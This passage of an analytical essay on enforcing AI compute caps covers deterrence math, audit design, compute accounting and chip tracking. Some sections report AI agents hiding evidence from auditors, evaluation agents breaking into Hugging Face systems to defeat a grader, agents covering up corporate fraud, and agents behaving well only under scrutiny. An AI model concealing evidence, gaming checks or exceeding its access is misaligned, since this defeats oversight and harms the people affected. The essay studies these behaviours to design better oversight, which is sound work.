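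The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of $70 billion, that is $2.1 billion, and the condition becomes:

chance of detection ≥ $200 million ÷ $2.1 billion ≈ 9.5%

Both fines appear here only to give a sense of scale, since neither punishes the breach of a cap.

A 10% chance of detection is harder to achieve than it sounds. If a regulator audits half of all reports, finds 30% of the breaches in them, and proves and fines 60% of those, the overall chance is 9%. The expected fine is then $189 million, and breaking the cap is still profitable. Regulators also don't always impose the maximum fine. If the company expected to pay a third of it, or $700 million, the chance of detection would have to be about 29% to deter it.

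Fines based on turnover are also weak against young companies. A start-up with a turnover of $100 million would face a fine of $3 million under the 3% rule. The EU law allows a fine of €15 million if that is higher, but this is still far below $200 million.

A regulator might instead order a company to delete any model it trained in breach of a cap. Deletion alone deters a breach only if detection is certain. With a 10% chance of losing the model, the company still has a 90% chance of keeping one that it couldn't otherwise have had. Deletion works better alongside a fine. If the company would lose the $200 million and also pay a $2.1 billion fine, a detection rate of 8.7% would be enough.

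In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine. Becker notes that people with experience of the courts generally think the chance of conviction matters more, though none of the leading theories of crime explained why. A regulator enforcing a compute cap also has a practical reason to work on detection, because the law usually fixes the maximum fine and the regulator can't raise it.

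### Making it cheaper to admit a breach

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add a choice to Becker's model. Someone who breaks a rule can admit it and pay a reduced fine without an inspection, or stay silent and risk the full one. They will admit the breach if:

reduced fine ≤ chance of detection × full fine

With a 10% chance of detection and a full fine of $2.1 billion, the company will admit the breach only if doing so costs $210 million or less. The reduced fine therefore has to be at least 90% below the full one. A 50% discount would still leave a fine of $1.05 billion, so no company facing these odds would come forward. Kaplow and Shavell think real discounts are often too small for this reason.

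The discount can also be too large. If admitting the breach cost $50 million, the company could exceed its cap, report the breach and keep $150 million. To deter the breach as well, the reduced fine must be at least as large as the gain, which in this example means between $200 million and $210 million. At a 20% chance of detection, the range would widen to between $200 million and $420 million.

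Kaplow and Shavell count the offender's gain as a benefit to society, so they accept that some people will break the rule and pay. A company that stood to gain $300 million would exceed the cap, admit it and pay $210 million. That may be tolerable for a cap meant to slow the growth of compute use, but a cap meant to prevent a dangerous model needs a much higher expected fine.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, self-reporting saves money because the authority doesn't have to inspect anyone who confesses. With so few large AI developers, the saving would be small. If two out of 20 companies admitted a breach, a regulator that audited 10% of the rest would average 1.8 audits instead of 2. Early warning is probably more valuable. Kaplow and Shavell mention that prompt news of a toxic spill can help limit the damage, and a regulator that heard about an oversized training run while it was still going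 could order the developer to pause it.

Timing should affect the discount too. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the reduction for confessing should be large when the police have little evidence and shrink as they gather more. Under a compute cap, the 90% discount could end when the regulator announces an audit of the period in question.

They give three reasons why people may still misreport. The discount may be too small. Some people underestimate the chance of detection or the size of the fine, or don't realise that they have broken a rule, like a firm that doesn't know a chemical it uses is regulated. Others have private reasons to think that nobody will catch them. All three apply to compute. A developer whose software fails to count the time after a crash may not know that it has anything to confess. And if the average chance of detection is 10% but one company knows that its own is 2%,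 its expected fine is only $42 million and it will ignore an offer to confess and pay $210 million, so the offer attracts the companies that the regulator was most likely to catch anyway.

Auditors weaken deterrence both when they miss breaches and when they accuse honest companies. Suppose the regulator audits 10% of companies, and an audit misses 30% of breaches and wrongly accuses 10% of honest companies. A company that exceeds its cap faces an expected fine of 10% × 70% × $2.1 billion, or $147 million. An honest company faces an expected fine of 10% × 10% × $2.1 billion, or $21 million. Honesty therefore saves only $126 million, and the regulator would have to audit nearly 16% of companies to raise that difference to $200 million. Estimates of training compute can be off by 30%, so companies near the cap are at risk of false accusations.

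### Audits that nobody can predict

The formula assumes that the company doesn't know whether an audit is coming. If it knew, it would stay within the cap only when an audit was coming.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. A company will comply if it is sure of an audit, but a regulator that is sure of compliance will skip the audit to save money, and then the company will cheat. The only stable outcome is for both sides to be unpredictable. In the simplest version, the regulator audits just often enough to make cheating unprofitable, which is 9.5% of the time in the running example. The company cheats just often enough to make audits worth their cost. If an audit costs $2 million and prevents $100 million of harm when it finds a breach, the company cheats 2% of the time.

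In this version, a higher fine only lets the regulator audit less often, and the company still cheats 2% of the time. A law that fixes the audit rate solves this problem, because the regulator can't cut back on audits when companies seem to be complying. At a fixed rate of 12%, the company in the example would never gain by cheating.

Whether a company reports truthfully also depends on how the regulator chooses which reports to audit. Suppose a company reports every two weeks, and the regulator can audit only three of the 26 reports each year. If it always picks the same three, the company can safely falsify the other 23. If it picks at random, each report has a 3 in 26 chance of being audited, or 11.5%, which is enough to deter. But if the regulator draws exactly three and has used them all by August, the company knows it is safe until the new year. It is better to make a separate draw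 for each report, with the same 11.5% chance every time, even though the number of audits will then vary from year to year.

A retrospective audit of the whole year reduces this problem if the evidence still exists. Regulators can also combine random audits with audits triggered by suspicious figures. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends this combination for groups of AI agents, which may otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

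### When the evidence can be hidden

A company that plans to exceed its cap can also plan to hide the excess. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this problem for AI agents that can alter the records an auditor will read. The working paper came out in October 2026 and hasn't been peer reviewed.

They find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions:

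- Evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it.
- The agent can't find out in advance whether it faces an audit.
- The penalty can be larger than the loss of the task's reward.

The evidence condition is the hardest to replace. An audit rate has to be high enough to deter the most profitable combination of cheating and hiding. The following invented figures apply this to the company with a $200 million gain and a $2.1 billion fine:

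| How much the company hides | Cost of hiding | Chance that an audit finds the breach | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 90% | 10.6% |
| Some evidence | $20 million | 30% | 28.6% |
| Most evidence | $120 million | 10% | 38.1% |
| All evidence | $150 million | 0% | No rate is enough |

In the second row, for example, the company keeps $180 million after paying to hide some of the evidence, so the audit rate × 30% × $2.1 billion must be at least $180 million.

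Leaving aside the last row, suppose the regulator audits 15% of the time. The company does best by hiding some of the evidence, and the regulator catches it 4.5% of the time (15% × 30%). If the regulator audits 25% of the time, hiding most of the evidence becomes more profitable, and the regulator catches the company only 2.5% of the time (25% × 10%). Gans and Holden show more generally that increased auditing deters some violators but leads the rest to hide more, which can lower the chance of catching them. A regulator therefore can't judge its audits by how many breaches they find, because finding fewer could mean either that companies are complying or that they are hiding better.

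In the last row, the company makes $50 million regardless of the fine or the audit rate. The regulator has to make erasure cost at least $50 million more, or reduce the gain from exceeding the cap by at least that much. Keeping copies of records outside the company's control and requiring a daily commitment to the job log would both help raise the cost of erasure.

Advance knowledge of the draw does similar damage. Suppose the company could spend $20 million to learn whether an audit was coming and then exceed the cap only when it wasn't. Its expected profit would be:

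(1 − audit rate) × $200 million − $20 million

This stays positive until the audit rate reaches 90%. The fine doesn't appear in the formula because the company never cheats when it would be fined. Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits with severe penalties, which look cheapest, are the most vulnerable to an agent that can find out in advance whether it will be audited. A regulator should therefore guard its audit list about as closely as the companies guard their models.

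The paper applies the three conditions to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to find answers by exploiting particular weaknesses. Many already had the answers by other means but expected a check on how they had got them, so they kept attacking systems to find a way to defeat the check. OpenAI's grader ran no such check. The first condition held because the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. The other two did not hold. OpenAI had settled the grader's design in advance, so the agents could benefit from learning about it. The worst penalty they expected was disqualification, which would leave them no worse off on tasks they couldn't solve honestly and couldn't deter agents that thought they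 were already disqualified.

Gans and Holden suggest giving agents credit for stopping when they can't complete a task by authorised means. A compute cap could do something similar by letting a developer that runs out of allowance save its model and resume in the next period. Stopping would then only delay the training run. Without that option, a developer whose run is 90% complete has a strong reason to finish it, especially if the worst penalty is losing a model that is useless unfinished. The fine should also grow with the size of the excess, so that a developer already over its limit still has a reason to stop.

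The paper studies AI agents whose provider writes their objectives, including how heavily they weigh a penalty. Gans and Holden say the mechanisms also apply to people, but companies differ from AI agents in two ways that matter. First, a regulator can't set fines as high as it likes, because the law limits them, companies can't pay more than they have, and severe penalties may drive companies abroad. Second, an AI agent may be able to hide evidence using its provider's resources rather than its own, whereas a company has to pay to hide it and usually has to involve staff who might talk. So the penalty condition is harder to meet with companies than with AI agents, while the evidence condition may be easier.

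### Danish taxpayers and the second report

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses a Danish experiment on deterrence with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent some people in both groups letters that threatened an audit.

The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had also reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. In the working-paper version, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) found that people who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income afterwards, which suggests that they had raised their estimate of the chance of detection. The letters threatening an audit also raised self-reported income,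 and more so when they gave a higher probability of an audit. These results are roughly what Becker's formula predicts if the chance of detection varies with the type of income.

Usage of rented chips is like salary income, because the provider can report the same hours as the customer. Usage of chips that a developer owns is more like cash earned on the side, because no rental provider can report it. The Danish results suggest that a regulator would gain more from requiring third parties to report usage wherever they exist than from threatening everyone with more audits.

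Some of this doesn't transfer well to compute caps. Danish employers routinely report wages, but a cloud company abroad may have no duty to report anything to the regulator. A letter can also change how likely an ordinary taxpayer thinks an audit is, whereas a large AI company has lawyers who probably know how often the regulator inspects. Finally, the audits measured only the evasion that auditors could find. They missed income that left no trace, much as an audit of compute would miss an unknown cluster.

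### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside audit is a check on self-reported data only if the auditor is honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could cause heavy pollution must submit a yearly audit, which they used to arrange and pay for themselves. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

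Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around two cities and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant couldn't choose another.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund.
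3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end, the colleges also checked some plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Soot and dust readings were especially suspicious. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the repeat visits found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

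Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from picking better firms. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39% of the plants just below the limit for soot and dust, compared with 14% in the repeat visits.

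The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts support each other. Without repeat visits, for example, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still take a bribe.

The lesson for compute is that requiring an outside audit isn't enough if the company chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator could copy the assigned auditors and the central fund almost unchanged. However, only a few firms may have the skills to audit an AI company, and developers will object to showing their research to outsiders they didn't choose. The regulator could also watch for reports that cluster just below a cap. Clustering was a sign of invented readings in Gujarat, but with compute it could be innocent, because a working gate will often stop a company just short of its limit.

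The repeat visits are harder to copy for training runs. A plant that polluted last week will probably pollute next week, so a second team can measure much the same thing again. Once a training run ends, a second auditor can examine only what it left behind.

### A meter that recognised the test

Auditors in Gujarat still arranged their visits in advance under the new rules, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls or run its boiler more gently on the day of the visit. Duflo and colleagues thought this was possible but didn't measure how often it happened.

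Volkswagen automated the same trick. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where some cars released up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped uncover the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust with portable instruments during ordinary driving.

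A developer's usage meter is software, and it could log every job during an inspection and skip some of them at other times. An inspector who tested the meter with a known job would find it accurate. The remedy is to measure normal operation without giving the system any clue that it is being tested. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* explores a similar idea for AI agents. An agent that can't tell a test from a real task may have to behave well in both.

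Cars are much easier to test secretly than data centres. Anyone can rent a Volkswagen and test it, and the result applies to millions of other cars that run the same software. A regulator cannot take away a developer's data centre to test it, and an accurate meter in one building is little evidence that the meter in the next is accurate. To measure usage without the developer's knowledge, the regulator would therefore need to have installed its own equipment beforehand.

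### Staff who talk and executives who sign

Rahman includes whistleblowing among the ways to detect hidden training. Large training runs need engineers, electricians and people to approve the bills, and any of them might tell the regulator. If 30 people know about a breach and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

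That alone would deter the company in the running example, since 26% of $2.1 billion is well over $200 million. If only five people know, the chance falls to about 5% and the breach is profitable again. These figures are probably optimistic, because colleagues have similar reasons to keep quiet, such as shares in the company, and if one person feels unable to speak in a workplace, the others are likely to feel the same.

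A regulator can make truthful reporting more likely by protecting and paying whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. At 10%, a fine of $2.1 billion would bring an informant $210 million, which should outweigh most employees' shares. A regulator could also require different people to run the chips, keep the usage log and pay the suppliers, so that a false report needs more accomplices. These people could also testify about the usage if the company deleted the log.

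Whistleblowers are much less useful when nobody knows that the report is wrong, as with a faulty clock or a forgotten cluster. They may also become scarcer if AI agents take over running training jobs and keeping records. *AI Agents Cover Fraud and Crime* (2026) tested agents in a simulated company with instructions to maximise its profit. In most cases, the agents suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect the company. Real agents with different instructions may behave better, but a regulator shouldn't count on a company's agents to report it.

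Personal liability gives the people who decide what to report a stronger reason to tell the truth. A fine on the company falls on its shareholders, and an executive who earned a bonus for releasing a model early may have left before the case ends. The US already requires the heads of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and those who knowingly certify a false one can go to prison. A compute law could require a named executive to certify each usage report in the same way.

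In Kaplow and Shavell's model, threatening prison for those who fail to report lets an authority achieve the same deterrence with fewer inspections. In the ideal version of the model, nobody goes to prison, because everyone prefers to confess. Kaplow and Shavell also cite an American law under which failing to report a release of hazardous substances can lead to prison, apart from any penalty for the release itself.

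Separate penalties for exceeding a compute cap and for filing a false report would be useful. If executives faced prison for any breach, one who discovered an accidental overshoot would have a strong reason to hide it. If they faced prison only for a false report, and an affordable fine for the overshoot, they would do better to admit it.

If executives are liable only for knowing lies, they have a reason to avoid finding things out. The law should therefore require whoever signs the report to make reasonable enquiries first. In the earlier example of a company that left a rented cluster out of its total, nobody lied, so the threat of punishment for lying would not have changed the report. An executive with a duty to check might have asked the finance department which clusters the company was paying for.

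## How can an auditor find compute missing from the report?

A company may discover a cluster missing from its usage log by asking its finance department which clusters it is paying for. An outside auditor has to find such gaps without relying on the company to look for them. For the chips on the company's list, the auditor checks that the declared jobs account for all the time the chips were available. Finding unlisted chips is a separate task, and the company's own records offer little help.

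### Accounting for every hour

The method for known chips is compute accounting, which compares declared work with the most the chips could have done. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, inspectors verify the register, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The calculation goes like this:

1. The auditor counts the chips and multiplies by the hours in the period to get the available GPU-hours.
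2. The auditor subtracts the time when chips were broken or switched off, if repair records or other evidence support it.
3. The auditor subtracts the GPU-hours of the declared jobs, after checking a sample of them.
4. The auditor works out how large a forbidden training run would fit into whatever is left.

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s and the audit covers a 30-day month:

| Entry | GPU-hours | Share |
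|---|---|---|
| Available (100,000 chips × 720 hours) | 72.0 million | 100% |
| Repairs and shutdowns | 2.2 million | 3% |
| Serving customers | 43.2 million | 60% |
| Declared training runs | 15.8 million | 22% |
| Declared research | 7.2 million | 10% |
| Unexplained | 3.6 million | 5% |

At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform this much computation in the month:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (30 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

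The unexplained 5% is therefore about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If the same share stays unexplained, the missing compute could include a complete training run of that size after 58 days.

The auditor has to add up the unaccounted-for compute across months, because a developer can save an unfinished model and resume training later. If the auditor started from zero each month, a developer could split a hidden training run over two months, and the compute missing from each month would look too small for a whole run.

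### How much error an audit can leave

To rule out a forbidden run, the auditor must get the unexplained share below this level:

largest safe share = limit ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × time)

For the company with 100,000 H100s, the results are:

| Limit on one run | Over two months | Over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 48% | 7.9% |

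An audit that accounted for 95% of a year's usage would be good enough for a limit of 10^26 but useless for a limit of 10^24, the level at which the draft treaty would ban pre-training. Audits of larger companies need to be more exact. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the American developer xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A 10^25 run would take up about 0.12% of those chips' capacity for a year.

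The total error in the audit has to stay within these percentages. If the auditor overlooks 1% of the chips, those 1,000 chips could perform 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. An auditor who works in FLOP throughout also has to allow for errors in utilisation. Recording 38% when the true figure was 40% would miss 5% of the computation. The 30% margin that the EU guidelines allow would leave room for three unreported runs of 10^25 FLOP every month.

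It is therefore safer to subtract in GPU-hours and convert only the remainder to FLOP. The auditor should assume a fairly high utilisation for the conversion, since a hidden run may be more efficient than the company's average job. At 50% utilisation instead of 40%, the unexplained 5% could be enough for a 10^25 FLOP run after 46 days.

Even a remainder of zero proves little if the company has overstated the size of its declared jobs. It could hide all 3.6 million hours by adding them to the entry for serving customers. Baker and colleagues list one option for preventing this, in which the auditor assumes that declared work ran efficiently and credits the company only with the hours an efficient operator would have needed. This makes padding pointless, but it also penalises honest companies that run less efficiently. If an efficient operator would reach 40% utilisation and the company reached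 only 35%, an eighth of its declared hours would count as unexplained.

The alternative is to check declared jobs directly, for instance by running part of a job again. Nobody can check them all, so the auditor picks GPU-hours at random, which makes large jobs more likely to come up. The chance of missing every false entry is:

(1 − false share of the log) ^ number of checks

If 5% of the logged hours are false, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.8% are false, the same chance requires 373 checks. Both figures hold only if the auditor recognises any false entry they check, which may be unrealistic for AI research code.

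The distribution of the unexplained hours also matters. If 5,000 chips have no declared work for a month, they could have trained a model together. If all 100,000 chips stand idle for 72 minutes a day, at scattered moments between jobs, the total is the same, but those hours would be much harder to use for a large run. An auditor who can see when the gaps occur can therefore accept a larger remainder than one who sees only the total.

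### What compute providers already record

When a developer rents its chips, the auditor can ask the company that owns them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, studied what compute providers know about their customers, drawing partly on interviews with providers and on their privacy policies. (They use "compute accounting" in a narrower sense, for estimating how much compute one customer used.) They found that providers already hold much of what a regulator would want:

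| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably by accepting slower work |
| Machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | To some extent, probably by accepting slower work |
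| Job | Code, training data, settings | No | Providers can't normally inspect it |

Billing records are the least detailed of these records but the hardest for a customer to falsify. They are enough to calculate what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget, the speed of the rented chips multiplied by the time the customer had them. A customer who rented 1,000 H100s for 30 days could have performed at most 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, even at peak speed. The provider can therefore rule out a 10^25 FLOP run on those chips that month without knowing anything about the job. Few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, so this test clears most of them.

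An empirical budget uses measurements instead, such as readings from counters on the chips. It is more precise, but it still gives only an upper limit for any one job, because some of the operations counted may have been for other jobs.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, turn these records into a regular check, which they call a compute provisioning audit. They have in mind a possible American rule that would let foreign cloud companies buy advanced US chips only if they limited how much compute they sold to certain customers. The audit has four steps:

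1. The provider gathers its allocation logs and billing or usage records and links them to each customer.
2. It calculates each customer's compute as peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.
3. It adds up the customer's jobs and compares the total with the GPU-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals and supporting records to the US export control agency or to an accredited auditor.

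The provider does all four steps itself. The comparison in step 3 would catch a job that the provider billed but forgot to log, but not one missing from both the billing records and the logs. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their proposed methods involve some trust in the companies, which could falsify the documents they hand over.

Step 2 has the same weakness as the hardware-based formula in the EU guidelines, because a provider that can't measure utilisation may use a default figure or estimate utilisation from power use.

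Six months is a long time between reports when enforcing a cap on training. A customer with 5,000 H100s could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 58 days and have the model in use for four months before the report arrived. The reports are more useful for checking the developer's own, since they would reveal a rented cluster that the developer had left out of its total.

### Where providers' records run out

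Each cloud provider sees only its own sales. Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP and providers report any customer who uses more than 5 × 10^24. A developer that buys 4 × 10^24 from each of three providers uses 1.2 × 10^25 without appearing in any report. Banks face a similar problem with customers who break up large payments, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information as banks do to detect fraud.

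The regulator could also set the reporting level far below the cap. If it were a tenth of the cap, a developer would need more than ten providers to exceed the cap without triggering a report. Heim and colleagues recommend recording both the rate at which a customer uses compute and the total, because a customer who trains a model in stages at several providers may use chips suspiciously fast at each one without reaching a suspicious total. All these checks depend on providers recognising the same customer under different names. Heim and colleagues warn that customers may give false identity details, and propose thorough background checks for the few who want very large clusters.

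A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to contradict its report. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) contrasts a cloud tenant, which controls only the software it runs, with an operator, which controls the machines and may be able to interfere with the monitoring. Heim and colleagues want the rules for compute providers to cover companies that supply their own compute, so that nobody can escape them by calling its usage internal. The developer would then have to file a provider's report as well as a user's, but neither would be an independent check on the other.

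Companies such as Google and Microsoft both sell compute and develop AI. An auditor can check the amount they claim to have sold against their customers' records. Suppose a company has a million chips and claims that outside customers used 700,000 of them. If the customers' records account for only 650,000, the company has to explain the other 50,000 as well as the 300,000 it says it kept. This method works best when the customers are independent, since a subsidiary or close partner might confirm whatever figure it was given. It also requires the auditor to contact many customers or a sample of them.

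### Counting chips from the factory onward

None of these methods finds chips the auditor doesn't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that these focus more on monitoring known chips than on tracking new ones or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less compute.

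New chips are easier to track than those already sold. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, so inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory. If every new chip went into a register, the search for hidden chips would only have to cover those sold before the register began.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But the data centres it catalogued housed only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites and relied on public sources, so a government could do better. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, about 1.1 million are in China's total and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten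 think that further work could trace most of these 4.5 million chips and leave around a million unaccounted for.

For a single company, the auditor can compare deliveries with what is on site:

expected chips = opening stock + deliveries − sales − scrapped chips

A company's chip imports can far exceed the number of chips found at its sites. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are mostly newer models, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in 26 days at 40% utilisation. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips were diverted to China.

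Inspectors can check a delivery record by visiting the site and comparing serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective but expensive, and warn that checking labels is not enough. In 2026, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the equipment works, and mention that a chip can also prove its identity cryptographically once it is switched on.

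A cheaper method is to ask the owner to send in particular chips at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a site such as a US embassy. As with sampling a job log, if 5% of the owner's chips are missing, 59 random requests give a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 0.5% are missing, it takes about 600 requests. Data centres already remove faulty chips, so a few extra removals shouldn't disrupt them much. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

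An auditor could also remotely check roughly where some chips are. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply, which gives a rough upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. This doesn't work while a chip is in transit or switched off, but Rahman argues that if many registered chips stopped responding, the authorities would at least know something was wrong.

### How uncertain a national inventory can be

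The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have supplied some of the demand. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its 90% range is more than fivefold, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI got there by two routes. The first begins with chips leaving legitimate supply chains. Indictments and news investigations contain allegations about nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then increases it to allow for smuggling that nobody detected. The second step makes the larger difference. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. The total then depends on how much of the smuggling has come to light:

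| Share detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 163,000 |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 10% | 1.3 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate for smuggling is about 25%, based partly on analogies with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The report's main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but one of its notes gives 10% to 60%. Nobody has a good way to narrow the range, because undetected smuggling can't be counted.

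The other route estimates the black market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI used ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million, although such extremes are unlikely in its simulations. This route gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, compared with 530,000 for the first. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both estimates depend heavily on what journalists and prosecutors happened to find.

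This uncertainty would overwhelm an audit of all the AI compute in China. Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by importing chips legally or making its own. An inspector with only those records would miss 19% of the country's total at the low end of the smuggling estimate and 57% at the high end. By comparison, the company in the earlier example had to leave less than 1% unexplained to satisfy a yearly limit of 10^25 FLOP.

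The smuggled chips are missing from American records, but Chinese officials could presumably count many of them, because selling them inside China is legal. Under a treaty, the US would still have no independent inventory good enough to check whether China's count was complete.

### Searching for buildings

Inspectors can also look for data centres directly. Large ones are fairly easy to find because they use a lot of electricity and need distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

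Electricity records become less useful at about the same point. Researchers estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. That is few enough to investigate one by one, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories use power in a similar way. At 0.1 megawatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres among millions of other businesses that use as much power. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that even at a known site, a power meter can only narrow the amount of hidden computation to a range.

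The size at which detection becomes difficult matters because of what a site of that size could do. At 40% utilisation:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^25 FLOP | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | Very likely |
| 10,000 | 29 days | Usually, unless someone deliberately hides it |
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | Difficult, because it resembles an ordinary commercial building |
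| 100 | 8 years | Nothing distinctive is visible from outside |
| 16 | 50 years | Could easily go unnoticed |

Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a determined government could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding the larger one would be difficult.

The last row comes from Rahman's paper of May 2026. Rahman concludes that the largest data centres cannot be hidden, but that heat and power monitoring could miss sites with about 16 H100-equivalents, the size at which the draft treaty would require registration. One such site is too small to threaten a limit of 10^25 FLOP, but Rahman worries that many of them could train a model together over the internet. The paper's simulations suggest that this is already feasible. The largest published run of that kind used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the results for larger runs are extrapolations.

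Spreading a run across many sites makes each building harder to find. But it also wastes computation, so the run needs more chips, which makes them easier to trace. Rahman therefore rates a chip register with location checks as highly effective against companies and moderately effective against states. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Using more sites also requires more staff, any of whom might talk. Rahman recommends inspecting suspicious places at short notice, since evidence from one site may lead to the others.

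Ordinary financial investigation should also work well against companies. A company that buys hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips leaves behind invoices, loan documents and shipping records, and the seller keeps copies. States can hide their purchases better, and their employees have more to fear from talking to a foreign inspector.

Nuclear inspectors who look only at declared sites can miss secret activity. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency later began to assess everything it knew about a country's nuclear activities together.

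An auditor of compute can do something similar by putting known and unknown chips into one upper limit:

most that could be hidden = (unexplained GPU-hours + possible unknown chips × hours) × FLOP per GPU-hour

Suppose the auditor of the company with 100,000 H100s has explained 99% of a year's use, but can't rule out from sales records that the company has another 2,000 chips. The unexplained 1% comes to 8.8 million GPU-hours and the possible extra chips to 17.5 million. Together they could perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Explaining every remaining hour on the known chips would reduce that only to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the auditor should visit the chip seller next.

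## Can independent measurement replace the developer's own meter?

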